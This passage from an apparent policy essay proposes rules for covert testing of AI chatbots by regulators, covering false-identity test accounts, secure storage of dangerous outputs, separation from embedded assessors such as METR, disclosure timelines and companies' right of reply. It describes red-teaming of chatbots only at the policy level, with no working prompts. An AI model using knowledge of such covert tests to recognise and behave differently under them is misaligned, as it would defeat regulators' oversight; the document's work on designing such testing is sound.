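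Human reviewers at the company spend time on tests as well. If reviewers at Meta's rivals had spent five minutes on one in twenty of the 45,000 prompts in a single round of Meta's tests, they would have lost nearly 190 hours they could have spent on cases involving real children. Careful audit researchers send each employer only as many applications as the statistics require, and cancel any appointments straight away. A chatbot tester can likewise work out beforehand how many attempts the test needs and make no more than that.

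Dangerous output remains a hazard after the test ends. Audit researchers normally limit who can see their raw data, store names separately from results, and delete what they no longer need. Without such precautions, files can leak, as happened with Meta's project. According to The Next Web, one spreadsheet listed the fake teenagers' names, email addresses, passwords and birth dates, and WIRED obtained another containing thousands of prompts. If reporters could get such files, someone looking for bomb plans might too. Testers should save only the parts of an answer they need to prove the failure, and encrypt them.

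The loss of trust is the hardest objection to answer. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether the volunteer reviewers would notice. The maintainers then went back over about 190 earlier contributions from the university because they no longer knew which ones they could trust. Their anger was understandable, since the researchers had used their unpaid time without asking.

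An AI company can't ban its regulator, but it can cooperate less. Embedded assessors such as METR depend on employees speaking frankly and on access that the company could withdraw. If a company suspected that its assessors were also opening undercover accounts, its lawyers might start sitting in on every conversation. Different organisations should therefore do the embedded assessments and the covert tests, and the covert testers should not use anything employees have told the assessors in confidence. The testers would miss some useful tips, but losing the assessors' access would be worse.

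Testing every company on the same terms should also reduce distrust, because no company can then take a test as an accusation. So should a briefing afterwards, like those Kutz described for federal agencies. Researchers call this debriefing. Some distrust will probably remain, but that seems acceptable when the company has made a public promise about safety and the tester has only used the product as a customer would.

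### Rules for a covert-testing law

A law on covert testing should name the body that may test and say that it may use false identities. It should also cover contractors and approved researchers, as Britain's testing defence can. But its protection must be broader than Britain's, covering computer-crime, copyright and possession laws as well as terms of service. Otherwise, a tester could be allowed to possess a dangerous answer but not to open the account used to get it. Someone outside the testing team should approve each plan, and a judge should do so if the plan goes beyond what an ordinary customer could do.

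The law should set limits that the testing body can't waive. Testers should not impersonate real people, take customers' data, or carry out any part of an attack that a chatbot has planned. Any test that could interrupt a live service should require a contact inside the company, as European bank tests do. Physical break-ins should require the building owner's consent, or testers could be jailed, as Coalfire's were in Iowa.

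Dangerous output should stay encrypted on computers without an internet connection, with a record of everyone who opens it. The law should set a date for deleting the output, perhaps a year after publication, unless a court still needs it as evidence. An inspector from outside the testing body should check the storage.

If a failure puts people in immediate danger, the tester should tell the company privately within a day or two, even if this ends the test early. The tester can wait until the test is over to report other failures. Reports should include the transcript and account details so that the company can check the findings against its own logs.

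The tester should then publish the results after a fixed period, such as 90 days. It should include passes as well as failures, since reporting only failures would make every company look worse than it is. It should name the companies once each has had enough tests for a fair comparison, and withhold prompts that still work.

The company needs a right of reply before publication. The European Union gives companies at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure against them, except in urgent cases. GAO printed the AI companies' letters in full and published its own evaluation of their comments. A statute could require both, and let the company ask an independent expert to regrade any answer it disputes. If the company relies on its own figures, as OpenAI did in its reply to GAO, it should have to give that expert the records behind them.
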